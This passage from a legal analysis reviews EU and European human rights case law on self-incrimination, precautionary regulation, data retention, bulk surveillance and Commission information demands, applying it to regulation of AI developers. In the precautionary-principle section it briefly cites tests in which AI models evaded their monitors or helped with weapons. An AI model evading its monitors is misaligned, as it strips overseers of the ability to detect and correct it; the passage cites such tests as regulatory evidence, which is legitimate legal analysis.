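The Court made an exception for phones and computers that employees also use privately. If access to them would seriously intrude on someone's private life, a court or independent administrative body must approve it first. A regulator investigating how a developer handled a dangerous model would have to follow this rule to access engineers' own phones. The rule would not help a developer resist a demand for model weights, because weights contain no one's correspondence.

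Freedom of expression, under Article 11, also covers commercial statements. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), a French mineral water company argued that a ban on advertising its water as low in sodium violated this freedom. The Court of Justice agreed that the freedom covered the company's labels and advertisements, but upheld the ban to protect consumers. An AI developer would more often object to being made to speak by the state. The German tobacco companies in Alexy's example could not rely on freedom of expression, because their packets attributed the warnings to health ministers and nobody would take them for the companies' own opinion. A developer that has to publish its own assessment of how dangerous its model is has a better argument, since readers will take the words as the developer's. But Article 11 also protects people who want to receive information, as the Sky case showed,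 so a government can rely on it to defend a duty to publish.

### The limited privilege against self-incrimination

A developer that breaks the AI Act risks a heavy fine, and its own answers may supply the evidence. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company objected to the Commission's questions about a suspected cartel, and the Court of Justice gave it a limited privilege against self-incrimination. As de Vries (2022) explains in *Recent Developments Concerning the Right to Silence and Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, a company must hand over documents even if they prove its guilt and must answer factual questions, but the Commission cannot compel answers that amount to admitting an infringement. The Court confirmed this rule in January 2021 in a case about the chip maker Qualcomm.

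Days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave an individual a much broader right to silence. Consob, Italy's financial regulator, had fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and a further €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he declined to answer its questions. According to *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021), a press release on the ruling, a person charged with insider dealing may not be penalised for withholding answers that might establish his liability, though he must still attend the hearing. The right covers plain facts as well as confessions, and the Court refused to apply its narrower rule for companies to DB.

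Outside competition law, it is unsettled how far the privilege against self-incrimination protects companies. De Vries noted in 2022 that the European Court of Human Rights had never ruled on whether companies have it, and thought it plausible that the *Orkem* rule would become the general one. In October 2025 the Administrative Court in Berlin gave a company less protection than *Orkem* does. A publisher that rented out its customers' addresses had refused to tell the data protection authority how many records it had passed to which advertisers. German law lets those under supervision refuse answers that would expose them to prosecution or a fine, but the court held that only human beings can use this right, because it protects human dignity. Clyde & Co, in *You have the right to remain silent* (2026), calls the reasoning outdated because the court relied on a 1997 decision of the Federal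 Constitutional Court. Since 2014, it points out, the Constitutional Court has also based the privilege on the rule of law, a principle companies can invoke. Clyde & Co is a law firm that advises companies, but its objection is serious, since the fine in such a case would fall on the company itself.

Under the *Orkem* rule, an AI developer would have to hand over existing logs and test results after an incident, but would not have to say whether it broke the law. A written account of what went wrong is harder to classify, because the facts alone may amount to an admission. One solution comes from German data protection law, which lets the authorities use a company's compulsory data breach report to fine it only if the company consents. A similar safeguard for AI incidents would deprive regulators of some evidence, but it would give developers less reason to leave things out of their reports.

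### How closely judges check

The right a company invokes also affects how closely a court checks the lawmaker's judgement (the intensity of review). In Amazon's case, the General Court reasoned that consumer protection involves political, economic and social choices and complex assessments, so it would strike down the law only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. This weakens the necessity stage considerably, because the court held that Amazon could not win merely by showing that a less restrictive measure was available. The court still examined Amazon's alternatives and found all of them less effective.

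The burden of proof also shifted. Under *Oakes* the state has to bring evidence, but here the court rejected Amazon's claim that dangerous products would not spread faster on a large platform because Amazon had no evidence for it. When Amazon attacked the Commission's cost estimates, the court replied that even over-optimistic estimates would not show that the law was manifestly disproportionate. Amazon lost on every right it had pleaded and said it intended to appeal, as SpaceDaily reported.

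Judges show this deference mainly to legislation. They examine the facts more closely when the Commission takes a decision against one company. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, even in a complex economic assessment. A developer would therefore have a better chance challenging a particular demand for its source code than the article of the AI Act that allows such demands.

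*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) is at the other extreme. In that judgment the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications, and it allowed the legislature only what was strictly necessary. Granger and Irion (2014), in *The Court of Justice and the Data Retention Directive*, quote the Court's list of what determines how strictly it reviews: the area concerned, the nature of the right, the nature and seriousness of the interference, and its purpose. They point out that the Court did not explain how serious an interference must be, or which rights must be affected, for strict review to apply. They suspect that it wanted to leave room for a different standard in market regulation.

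The AI Act is largely market regulation, which favours the Commission, but that would not settle how strictly the Court reviews it. The EU also adopted the data retention directive as a market measure, and the Court still reviewed it strictly because of its effect on people's privacy.

### Acting on uncertain risks

Even a deferential court needs some reason to believe that a danger exists. When the danger is uncertain, EU courts apply the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before scientists have settled whether a risk is real. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had been adding small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed growth, and scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's governments, banned four of these additives, although nobody had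 proved the link. Pfizer, the only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban and lost, even though the EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court required the authorities to obtain a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, from independent experts working transparently. They did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or how serious it would be. Waiting until people fell ill would have defeated the purpose of precaution. Politicians could then decide how much risk society should accept, and could reject the experts' advice only for reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Council met this test with studies linking the additives to resistance in humans,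 and the court gave weight to the fact that resistance is almost irreversible.

The court refused, however, to let authorities act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. It reasoned that a risk involves some probability of harm, and that nobody can prove a product will never cause any, so a government allowed to act on conjecture could ban anything. The court also upheld the ban on another additive, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on it. According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), research on related antibiotics was enough.

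These cases concerned food and health, so a government would have to persuade the courts to extend the principle to AI. If it succeeded, it could rely on tests in which models gave real help with a weapon or evaded their monitors, and on results from similar models, without studying every model separately. It could not rely on a scenario that nobody had connected to anything a model has done. This standard is stricter than Alexy's formula, under which evidence that is "not evidently false" can support a light interference. But a court might reasonably require less evidence for a disclosure duty than for a ban, because the duty is much milder and can produce the evidence that a scientific assessment needs, much of which only developers hold.

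### Whether companies deserve weaker protection

The main argument for protecting companies less is that some rights exist to protect human dignity and autonomy, which companies lack. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, used this argument in DB's case to distinguish people from companies. De Vries replies that the privilege against self-incrimination also serves fair trials, and a company can suffer an unfair trial. The dignity argument therefore justifies narrower protection but not the complete exclusion that the Berlin court chose. The argument for weak protection of business freedom is instead that companies that lose money can often raise prices or change their products, while the people they might harm may have no comparable remedy.

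Critics object that there are always people behind the company. *Procedural themes in EU merger enforcement*, on Mondaq, recounts how the French media groups Vivendi and Lagardère invoked the right to private life to resist the Commission's demand for messages from personal phones and private email accounts. The Portuguese judgment largely meets this objection for employees by requiring prior independent review when a seizure could expose their private lives, but it does not give the company's own business records the same protection.

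Users' rights can also make review stricter. The data retention directive imposed duties on phone and internet companies, but the Court reviewed it strictly because the records described customers' lives. If a regulator's access to a model exposed users' conversations, the strictness of review would depend on the users' rights rather than the developer's weaker ones.

Small developers are harder to fit into this scheme, because they rely on the same business freedom as large ones and differ only in how heavily the duty burdens them. The General Court accepted heavy duties for Amazon partly because platforms with an enormous reach can cause harm on a different scale. That reasoning does not apply to a small company whose model few people use, and a fixed cost that Amazon would barely notice could close it. The AI Act's basic documentation duties have no revenue threshold like the $500 million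 in the American state laws, so a small provider has a better argument than a large one that the cost is disproportionate. De Vries notes that a human being can count as an "undertaking" in EU competition law, and that nobody knows whether the privilege against self-incrimination would give such a person DB's right to silence or only *Orkem*'s. Someone who builds and sells a model alone could face the same uncertainty.

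## How courts judged data retention and bulk surveillance

The strictest review in EU law developed in cases about governments requiring phone companies to keep records of their customers' calls and messages. The records include traffic data (who contacted whom, when, for how long and with what device) and location data (which mast a phone was using), but not what people said or wrote.

### A directive that covered everyone

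A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep these records on all their customers for between six months and two years, so that the police could ask for them. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged it in the Irish High Court as the owner of a mobile phone. In Austria, the state government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals challenged the national law implementing the directive. The Court of Justice heard the two cases together.

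In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the judges first found that the companies' storage of the records and the authorities' access to them each interfered with the customers' rights, even if the records were not sensitive and no one had suffered from their storage. They considered the interference particularly serious because the records taken together can reveal a person's habits, home, movements and social circle. They added that people who are never told when someone uses their data are likely to feel under constant surveillance.

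The directive passed every stage of review before necessity. It respected the essence of the right to private life because it gave nobody access to the content of communications, and the essence of data protection because it included some security rules. Its official purpose was to harmonise national rules, but the judges assessed its practical purpose, fighting serious crime, and accepted it. On suitability, two of the Austrian challengers and the Portuguese government pointed out that criminals could use anonymous services or services outside the directive's scope. The Court replied that this made the measure less useful but not unsuitable.

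The directive failed the test of strict necessity. The judges examined whether the legislature had limited each part of it to what was needed to fight serious crime. They wanted clear and precise rules on its scope and minimum safeguards against abuse.

In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the EU Court of Justice found that the Data Retention Directive lacked clear limits on the interference with privacy and sufficient safeguards against abuse of the data. The directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy. It left each country to define "serious crime", set no limit on how many officials could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The minimum retention period of six months applied to every kind of record, regardless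 of its usefulness, and the directive gave no criteria for choosing a longer period. Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data. They did not have to destroy it irreversibly when the retention period ended, or store it in the EU, where an independent authority could supervise its protection.

The Court declared the directive invalid but listed so many defects that nobody could be sure which ones were decisive. A government could therefore hope to keep records on everyone if it wrote better rules on access and security.

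### Why better safeguards were not enough

The day after the judgment, Tele2 Sverige, a Swedish phone company, told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records. The regulator ordered it to resume because Swedish law still required companies to keep them. In July 2014, Britain passed an emergency law that let the Home Secretary order companies to keep records for up to a year. Tom Watson, a member of parliament, was among those who challenged the law, and both disputes reached the Court of Justice.

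The judges now applied an older directive, from 2002, which makes electronic communications confidential. It lets member states make exceptions for a closed list of aims, including national security and the prosecution of crime, if the exceptions are necessary and proportionate. The British government argued that the directive did not cover rules on police access to the records. The Court disagreed, because the national laws governed what companies did with their customers' data, and the directive regulates those companies.

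In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state may not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. Confidentiality is supposed to be the rule, but a law requiring everyone's data to be stored makes retention the rule. Such a law also requires no link between the data and a threat to public security, and better safeguards could not fix either problem.

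The Court went further than before, holding that the records allow someone to build a profile "no less sensitive" than the content of the communications. This is hard to reconcile with its view that the laws respected the essence of privacy because they did not cover content. If the records reveal as much as the content does, the distinction between them protects people less than it appears to.

The Court also said that a state may order targeted retention to fight serious crime if it limits the kinds of data, the means of communication, the people and the period to what is strictly necessary. The state must have objective evidence that the data of the people it selects are likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime. It may instead select an area if the evidence shows a high risk of serious offences there.

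Access to the data needs separate justification. Generally, the authorities may see only the data of people suspected of involvement in a serious crime. In terrorism cases they may also see other people's data if there is objective evidence that it could help in the specific case. The authorities must submit a reasoned request to a court or independent administrative body and wait for its decision, except in urgent cases. They must tell the people affected once this can no longer harm the investigation, so that those people can challenge the intrusion. The companies must keep the data in the EU, give it especially strong protection and destroy it when the retention period ends.

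The Court ruled out general retention because it thought the intrusion too great, and it did not compare how well general and targeted retention work. Targeted retention is clearly less effective, because the police seldom know in advance who will commit a murder or where, and so cannot tell a company to start keeping that person's records beforehand. This would normally count against it as an alternative at the necessity stage. The Court was therefore making a judgement about balancing under the name of necessity. Tsakyrakis could reasonably cite the ruling as a moral judgement presented as a technical one, though the Court did give its reasons openly.

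### The ladder of aims and intrusions

A slight intrusion on privacy does not need a very important aim to justify it. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating the robbery of a man's phone asked for the names of people who had activated SIM cards in it during the following twelve days. The robbery was not serious enough to justify access to traffic and location data, but the Court allowed the request because a name and address linked to a SIM card reveal little about anyone's private life.

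In October 2020 the Court developed this idea in two judgments. The first, *Privacy International*, concerned the British intelligence agencies, which had been receiving traffic and location data in bulk from phone companies under a 1984 law. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about the agencies. As *When is mass surveillance justified* (Woods, 2020) explains, the tribunal asked the Court whether EU law covered the agencies' activities and, if so, whether the *Tele2* requirements or any others applied. The tribunal worried that those requirements would cripple the agencies, which used the data to find unknown threats.

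The Court held that EU law applied because the British government had ordered companies to hand over the data. It also held that a state may not require companies to transmit everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. Handing over all the data gives the agencies general access, without any check on whether there is a reason to look at a particular person.

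*La Quadrature du Net*, the second judgment, arose from cases in France and Belgium about data that stayed with the companies, and it gave governments some of what they had asked for. *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), the Court's press release on both judgments, explains that a state facing a serious threat to its national security may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state may extend it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review it.

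The Court also allowed general retention of two less revealing kinds of data: the IP address a communication comes from, which identifies an internet connection, and civil identity, meaning the names and contact details of a service's users. After a crime or an attack, or on reasonable suspicion of one, a state may order companies to preserve data they would otherwise delete (expedited retention). Agencies may collect data in real time only about people they have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, and only after independent approval.

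Together with later rulings, these exceptions form a ladder, on which a more serious intrusion needs a more important aim.

| Aim | What a state may order companies to keep | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National security, during a serious threat | Everyone's traffic and location data | A genuine and present or foreseeable threat; a limited, renewable period; independent review of the order |
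| Fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security | Traffic and location data of selected people or places; data frozen after an offence; everyone's IP addresses | Objective criteria for the selection; a limited period |
| Fighting crime in general | Everyone's civil identity data; since 2024, also everyone's IP addresses | For IP addresses, a limited period and strict separation from other data |

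This approach turns Alexy's Law of Balancing into fixed categories. Governments get some predictability because they can look up what a given aim allows, but they also have a reason to describe their aims in the most serious terms available. According to Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, France and Denmark have in practice made retention for national security permanent, although the Court arguably meant it to be exceptional. They write for the digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol, which campaign against mass retention. Tzanou and Karyda, in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, ask in their subtitle whether the 2020 judgments were one step forward and two steps back.

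The judgments did little for defendants whom the police had caught by using unlawfully stored data. The Court held that national law determines whether a criminal court may use such evidence, except that judges must disregard it if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively.

### Who may approve access

In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian court had sentenced a woman, H.K., to two years in prison for several thefts, some of goods worth only a few euros, for using another person's bank card, and for violence against people involved in court proceedings. Part of the evidence came from her phone records, which the police had obtained with a prosecutor's permission. The Estonian Supreme Court asked whether records covering a short period might be harmless enough to use against ordinary crime, and whether a prosecutor counted as an independent authority.

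The Court of Justice held that only serious crime or a serious threat to public security can justify access to traffic and location data, however short the period. Even a few days of data can reveal a great deal about someone, and nobody can tell how much before looking at it. The Court also held that an Estonian prosecutor could not approve access, because prosecutors there direct the investigation and may later bring the charges. Whoever approves a request must be a third party to the case who can weigh the needs of the investigation against the person's privacy. The prosecutor's duty under Estonian law to look for evidence in the suspect's favour did not change this. Nor did the possibility of later court review, since the authorities would already have seen the data by then.

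The Court faced much harder facts in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022). An Irish jury had convicted Graham Dwyer in 2015 of murdering Elaine O'Hara, and mobile phone data had been key to the verdict (Euronews, 2021). Irish law made companies keep such data on everyone for two years and let a senior police officer request it. Dwyer argued that the law violated his right to privacy.

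The EU Court of Justice confirmed that general retention of communications data to fight crime is unlawful, even if it helps to solve murders. The Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security, which can justify general retention. The Court refused because a threat to national security has to be genuine and at least foreseeable, while crime is always present, so the exception would have allowed general retention at all times. Denmark wanted the police to be able to use data that companies were already keeping for national security. The Court refused that too, because police access would then depend on whether the country happened to be under threat. A state may not use data it obtained for a more important aim to pursue a less important one.

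Governments again argued that targeted retention is less effective, and this time the Court responded. It said that the success of criminal proceedings depends on all the methods investigators have, taken together, and it explained how far the milder methods could go. A state may target retention at areas with a high average crime rate, or at places such as airports, railway stations and ports, without evidence that anyone is planning a crime there. After a murder, it may order companies to preserve the data of the victim and of people around the victim. It may also require shops to check the identity of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card.

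The reply answers only part of the objection. Companies keep some data for their own purposes, such as billing, and an order to freeze data can preserve only what they still have. Such an order would have been of little use in Dwyer's case, because the police identified O'Hara's remains more than a year after she disappeared. The Court accepted that some crimes will go unsolved.

The Court of Justice also ruled that a police officer cannot be the independent reviewer, even with help from a police unit that has some autonomy. The Irish courts nevertheless admitted the phone evidence against Dwyer under national rules, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024.

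A lawful retention scheme needs a time limit, but a short limit does not make up for a lack of targeting. Germany had cut retention to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data, and had excluded emails. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the EU Court of Justice still found the law incompatible with EU law, because a few weeks of data can be enough to draw precise conclusions about someone's life.

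### The French anti-piracy system

The Court relaxed its position on IP addresses in April 2024, in a second case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net. The French authority Hadopi (part of the media regulator Arcom since 2022) warned people suspected of sharing copyrighted films and music online. Copyright holders' organisations recorded the IP addresses of people who offered files on file-sharing networks. Hadopi asked internet providers for the names behind the addresses and sent a first warning, then a second. If the sharing continued, it could refer the case to prosecutors, and the usual penalty was a small fine.

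Under the 2020 rules, France should have lost, because keeping everyone's IP addresses was a serious interference that only serious crime could justify, and sharing a film was not considered a serious crime. In a rare sitting of all its judges, the Court held that keeping IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference, because the danger comes from combining them with other data. If national law requires a "watertight" separation between IP addresses and every other category of data, the addresses alone do not allow precise conclusions about a person's life, and the state may keep them to fight crime of any kind. The Court added that for offences committed entirely online, an IP address may be the only lead, and that without it such offences might systematically go unpunished.

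Identifying the person behind an IP address is usually harmless, so Hadopi did not need prior independent review for the first and second warnings. Before a possible referral to prosecutors, however, its officials would again link a person's name with the titles of the files, which can reveal someone's politics or sexuality. A court or independent body must approve that step, and the approval cannot be fully automated. The judges also required France to have an independent body check the system regularly.

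The Court had previously measured an interference by the kind of data and the number of people affected. In its 2024 judgment, it also considered what the holder of the data was technically able to do with it. A system designed to limit those uses could therefore make a serious interference a minor one, which gave governments that wanted general retention an argument to develop.

### The Szpunar opinion

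Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the Hadopi case, developed it himself on 3 September 2026, in *Académie Fiscale* (C-661/24). The case concerns a Belgian law of 2022 that governs how communications companies retain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. Berthélémy and Lund, one of whose organisations has a member among the challengers, say that two earlier Belgian retention laws were struck down after the Court's previous judgments. The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2022 law in 2024, including the provisions on retention by area, which Berthélémy and Lund argue cover almost the whole country. Those provisions are not before the Court of Justice, so it cannot use this case to decide how large a targeted area may be.

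Szpunar proposes extending the 2024 reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. According to *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, a state could then order general retention for any of the aims in the 2002 directive, including fighting crime. Companies would have to keep the categories of data genuinely separate for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about users' lives. Retention would also have to be limited to what is strictly necessary.

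He still thinks the Belgian law fails because it is too unclear and lacks sufficient safeguards. It covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation, and in certain circumstances companies can choose what to keep and can extend the retention period.

His reasons are partly practical. Under the ladder, companies must keep separate, overlapping collections of data for national security, serious crime and ordinary crime, and he fears this multiplies the risk of leaks and misuse. Berthélémy and Lund accept that the system has become complicated, but they blame the exceptions the Court has added since 2020 and would simplify it by returning to the stricter rule. They also object that the Court has always treated storage and access as separate interferences, so a state interferes with people's rights by having their data stored, even if nobody looks at it.

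Szpunar claims only that separation makes storage less serious, which the Court has accepted for IP addresses, so that objection is weaker against him than against a claim that separation makes storage harmless. Location data are a harder case. An IP address on its own reveals little, but a year of one phone's movements shows where its owner sleeps, works and worships, and keeping the movements apart from the call records would not hide this. For separation to work, companies would probably also have to split the location records themselves or detach them from any identifiable phone, which would make them much less useful to investigators. Prosecutors tied Dwyer to an unregistered phone partly by comparing its movements with those of his work phone, and a watertight system is meant to prevent that kind of combination.

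If the Court adopted the opinion, it would affect other countries too. Ireland, for example, might have to amend its 2022 law, which replaced the rules in Dwyer's case. The Irish law firm Matheson's *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* notes that the law requires good security and limits access but does not expressly require companies to separate categories of data.

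The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by late November 2026. But Szpunar persuaded the Court in the Hadopi case, and many governments support general retention, so the Court may well follow him at least in part.

### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights started from a different kind of surveillance, bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency taps the cables that carry international communications, filters the traffic with search terms called selectors (such as an email address), and has analysts read some of what remains. Unlike retention by phone companies, bulk interception captures the content of communications. Campaigners and journalists challenged the British system after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, revealed its extent in 2013. On 25 May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber decided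 their case, *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, together with *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, brought by a Swedish public-interest law foundation.

The judges accepted bulk interception in principle. They considered it vital for discovering threats to national security, especially from people not yet known to the authorities. They gave each state wide latitude to decide whether it needs such a system, but much less in how it runs one. The court requires reasonable suspicion for tapping one person's phone, but the judges thought that requirement made no sense for a system meant to find unknown people.

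In place of suspicion, the court requires "end-to-end safeguards". It divides the process into four steps: collecting the communications, applying the selectors, having analysts examine the results, and keeping and using them or passing them to others. The interference grows with each step, so the protection has to grow too. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every step, a body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, and there must be supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards. To decide whether a country meets this standard, the court looks at whether its law clearly defines:

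1. the grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for approval;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for sharing it with others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the authorities must destroy the material;
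7. how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about violations;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and with what powers.

The court assesses the system as a whole, so strength on one point can partly make up for weakness on another. Britain lost because a government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. The warrant applications also did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

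Sweden had a special court that approved interception in advance, and its law came much closer to meeting the requirements, but it failed on three points. It had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. It did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. It also lacked an effective review afterwards, partly because people who complained did not receive reasoned decisions.

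All of these defects are procedural, so a government could fix them without collecting less data. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who thought the majority had not gone far enough in the British case, warned that the judgment opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe. He wanted the court to require a link to suspicion, as it does for ordinary wiretaps. The majority justified bulk interception as a way to find unknown threats, but it did not explain how anyone outside the agencies could tell whether the procedures restrain analysts in practice. Whether they do depends on how much the supervisors see and whether they are willing to intervene.

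### Encryption and the users who were not under suspicion

The court was much less lenient in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 the Russian security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users whom it suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram's "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The company refused, explaining that it could not comply without creating a weakness that would affect everyone who used the feature. A Russian court fined it, and another ordered internet providers to block the service.

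Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Russian law, which required messaging services to keep the content of all communications for six months and data about them for a year. Services also had to give the security services access and supply anything needed for decryption. The court found that the law covered everyone regardless of suspicion and gave the security services the technical means to bypass any authorisation procedure. It held that the law impaired the very essence of the right to private life.

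The court found the duty to decrypt messages disproportionate, in reasoning that closely followed the necessity stage. The aim was legitimate, but a weakness that lets the authorities read six people's messages also exposes millions of others to criminals, foreign spies and their own government. Investigators had other ways to reach a suspect's messages that did not weaken everyone's protection.

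A measure can thus fail proportionality review because of its effect on people it does not target, even if there is good reason to target the others. An AI developer could argue similarly against a demand to store or transfer model weights in a way that made theft easier. It would have to show a real increase in risk, as Telegram could for encryption, and a regulator could respond by accepting access on the developer's premises instead.

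### Where the two courts differ

The EU Court of Justice limits what data a state may order to be collected, while the European Court of Human Rights mainly limits how a state may collect and use data. At least until Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, EU law did not allow a government to have everyone's traffic and location data stored to fight crime, whatever the safeguards. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to intercept the content of vast numbers of communications if its procedures are adequate.

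Part of the difference comes from the legal texts. EU states are bound by the 2002 directive, which makes confidentiality the rule, and by Article 8 of the Charter, a separate right to data protection that the Convention lacks. In *Tele2*, the English Court of Appeal asked whether the Charter protects people more than the Convention does. The Court of Justice declined to answer because the question did not affect the dispute, but it noted that EU law may give more protection. The cases also differed in purpose, since bulk interception serves mostly foreign intelligence, while most of the retention cases were about ordinary policing.

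The gap between the Court of Justice and the Strasbourg court is narrower on national security. Since 2020 the Court of Justice has also accepted general data retention during a serious threat. But it still forbids companies to hand everything over to the intelligence agencies under a general order, while the Strasbourg court lets agencies collect communications in bulk themselves.

The European Court of Human Rights has moved towards the Court of Justice's position on retaining data to fight crime. Two days after *Podchasov*, it decided *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, the case of a former judge convicted of taking bribes, partly with the help of phone records. Slovenian companies had to keep everyone's records for fourteen months. The Strasbourg court relied on the Court of Justice's judgments to find a violation, and it held that access to the data could not be lawful if the storage was not. If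 the Court of Justice now follows Advocate General Szpunar, it could accept general retention for fighting crime shortly after the Strasbourg court turned against it.

Both courts agree that someone independent must approve access. They have rejected a prosecutor, a police officer and a minister for this role because each was too close to the investigation or the government.

| Feature | What sank a scheme | What saved one, or would have |
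|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone, without any link to serious crime (*Digital Rights Ireland*, *Tele2*, *G.D.*) | Selection by objective evidence; everyone only during a serious threat to national security |
| Kind of data | Traffic and location data that together reveal a person's life | Names alone; IP addresses in strict separation from other data |
| Period | No objective criteria (*Digital Rights Ireland*); a short period did not rescue a general scheme (*SpaceNet*) | A limited period, then irreversible destruction |
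| Approval | A prosecutor (*Prokuratuur*), a police officer (*G.D.*), a minister (*Big Brother Watch*) | A court or independent body, before access |
| Review afterwards | No effective review (*Centrum för rättvisa*) | An independent body with power to act on violations |
| Effect on other people | Weaker encryption for all users (*Podchasov*) | Methods that reach only the suspect |

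## How courts judged information demands on companies and public registers

Most duties on AI developers concern the company's own information, such as internal documents, test results and methods, rather than customer records. EU courts have reviewed demands for such information in a competition investigation into Facebook and in Amazon's challenge to the Digital Services Act. In two cases about company registers, they have also decided when a state may publish information that it can lawfully collect.

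### Searching Facebook's files

In December 2018 a committee of the British Parliament published some of Facebook's internal documents. The European Commission thought the documents pointed to breaches of competition law, such as cutting rivals off from Facebook's data, and in March 2019 it sent the company more than 100 questions. Facebook chose the search terms for finding documents, and its outside lawyers checked the results for relevance.

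In November 2019 the Commission took over the search and ordered Facebook to hand over every document since 2013 that any of 58 people had written or received and that contained certain search terms. Facebook objected, and in May 2020 the Commission issued a new order covering three people and fewer terms, with a possible penalty of €8 million a day. Facebook had to hand over everything the searches found, whether or not its lawyers thought it relevant.

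Meta lost its challenge in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). The ruling was the EU courts' first on requests by search term, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023).

Competition law lets the Commission require "all necessary information". The General Court held that information counts as necessary if, when the Commission asked for it, officials had reasonable grounds to think it might help them establish whether the suspected infringement had taken place. This test is looser than the necessity stage of proportionality review, because judges do not consider whether a milder request would have worked as well. But the Commission must state its suspicion precisely so that judges can tell whether the information was necessary.

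Meta argued that phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "not good for us" come up in everyday conversation, and that searching for them was a fishing expedition. The Commission showed where each phrase came from. In one email, for example, a Facebook employee told two colleagues to deny certain companies access to Facebook's programming interfaces and called a related strategic decision the "big question". The court accepted that replies and later emails might use the same words. It added that a search does not become unlawful just because it also finds many irrelevant documents.

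The court refused to assess the request as a whole. It examined only the terms that Meta had attacked in its original application and presumed the others were lawful. At a later hearing, Meta counted around 2,500 terms in this case and 600 in a parallel case about Facebook Marketplace, and said it had to produce almost a million documents, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta hits out at EU investigations over 'aberrant' requests for information*. The Commission's lawyer put the number of terms in the hundreds and said Meta itself had first chosen many of them. Even a few hundred terms would be hard to contest one by one, and a request could be excessive in total even if each term was defensible.

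### The virtual data room

Some of the documents the Commission demanded from Facebook had nothing to do with its business and contained sensitive personal information. In October 2020 the president of the General Court suspended the demand for these documents until the Commission set up a virtual data room procedure. Under this procedure, Facebook sends the documents separately and may remove people's names, though the Commission can ask for the full version if the investigation requires it. As few investigators as possible read the documents, in the presence of an equal number of Facebook's lawyers, who can comment before any document goes on the case file. If the two sides still disagree, Facebook can take the matter to a director in the Commission's competition department.

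That director works for the investigating authority, so the procedure lacks the prior independent review that the Court of Justice requires before police can access phone records. The General Court still found the procedure sufficient under Article 7 of the Charter.

Meta proposed milder methods. Its lawyers could decide which documents were relevant, or describe the sensitive ones without handing them over, or the Commission could seek the consent of the people concerned. The court answered that a company under investigation might then leave out documents the Commission would have considered relevant, and that nobody could check. Consent was unnecessary because Meta had a legal duty to produce the documents. The court took the cut from 58 people to three as evidence that the Commission had weighed people's privacy against the needs of its investigation.

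The argument about checking would also count against an AI developer that wanted to choose which test results an authority sees after an incident.

The data room does not cover documents that mix business with private matters. Meta gave eight examples, including an email about the sender's difficulties with teenage children and a job applicant's CV, but the court was not persuaded that any showed a gap in the protection. Meta also feared that its files could reach claimants in American lawsuits, which the court called hypothetical. Commission officials may not disclose business secrets or use the documents for another purpose, and the judges saw no reason to assume that they would break these rules. The Commission may, however, develop the scope of its investigation in light of what it finds.

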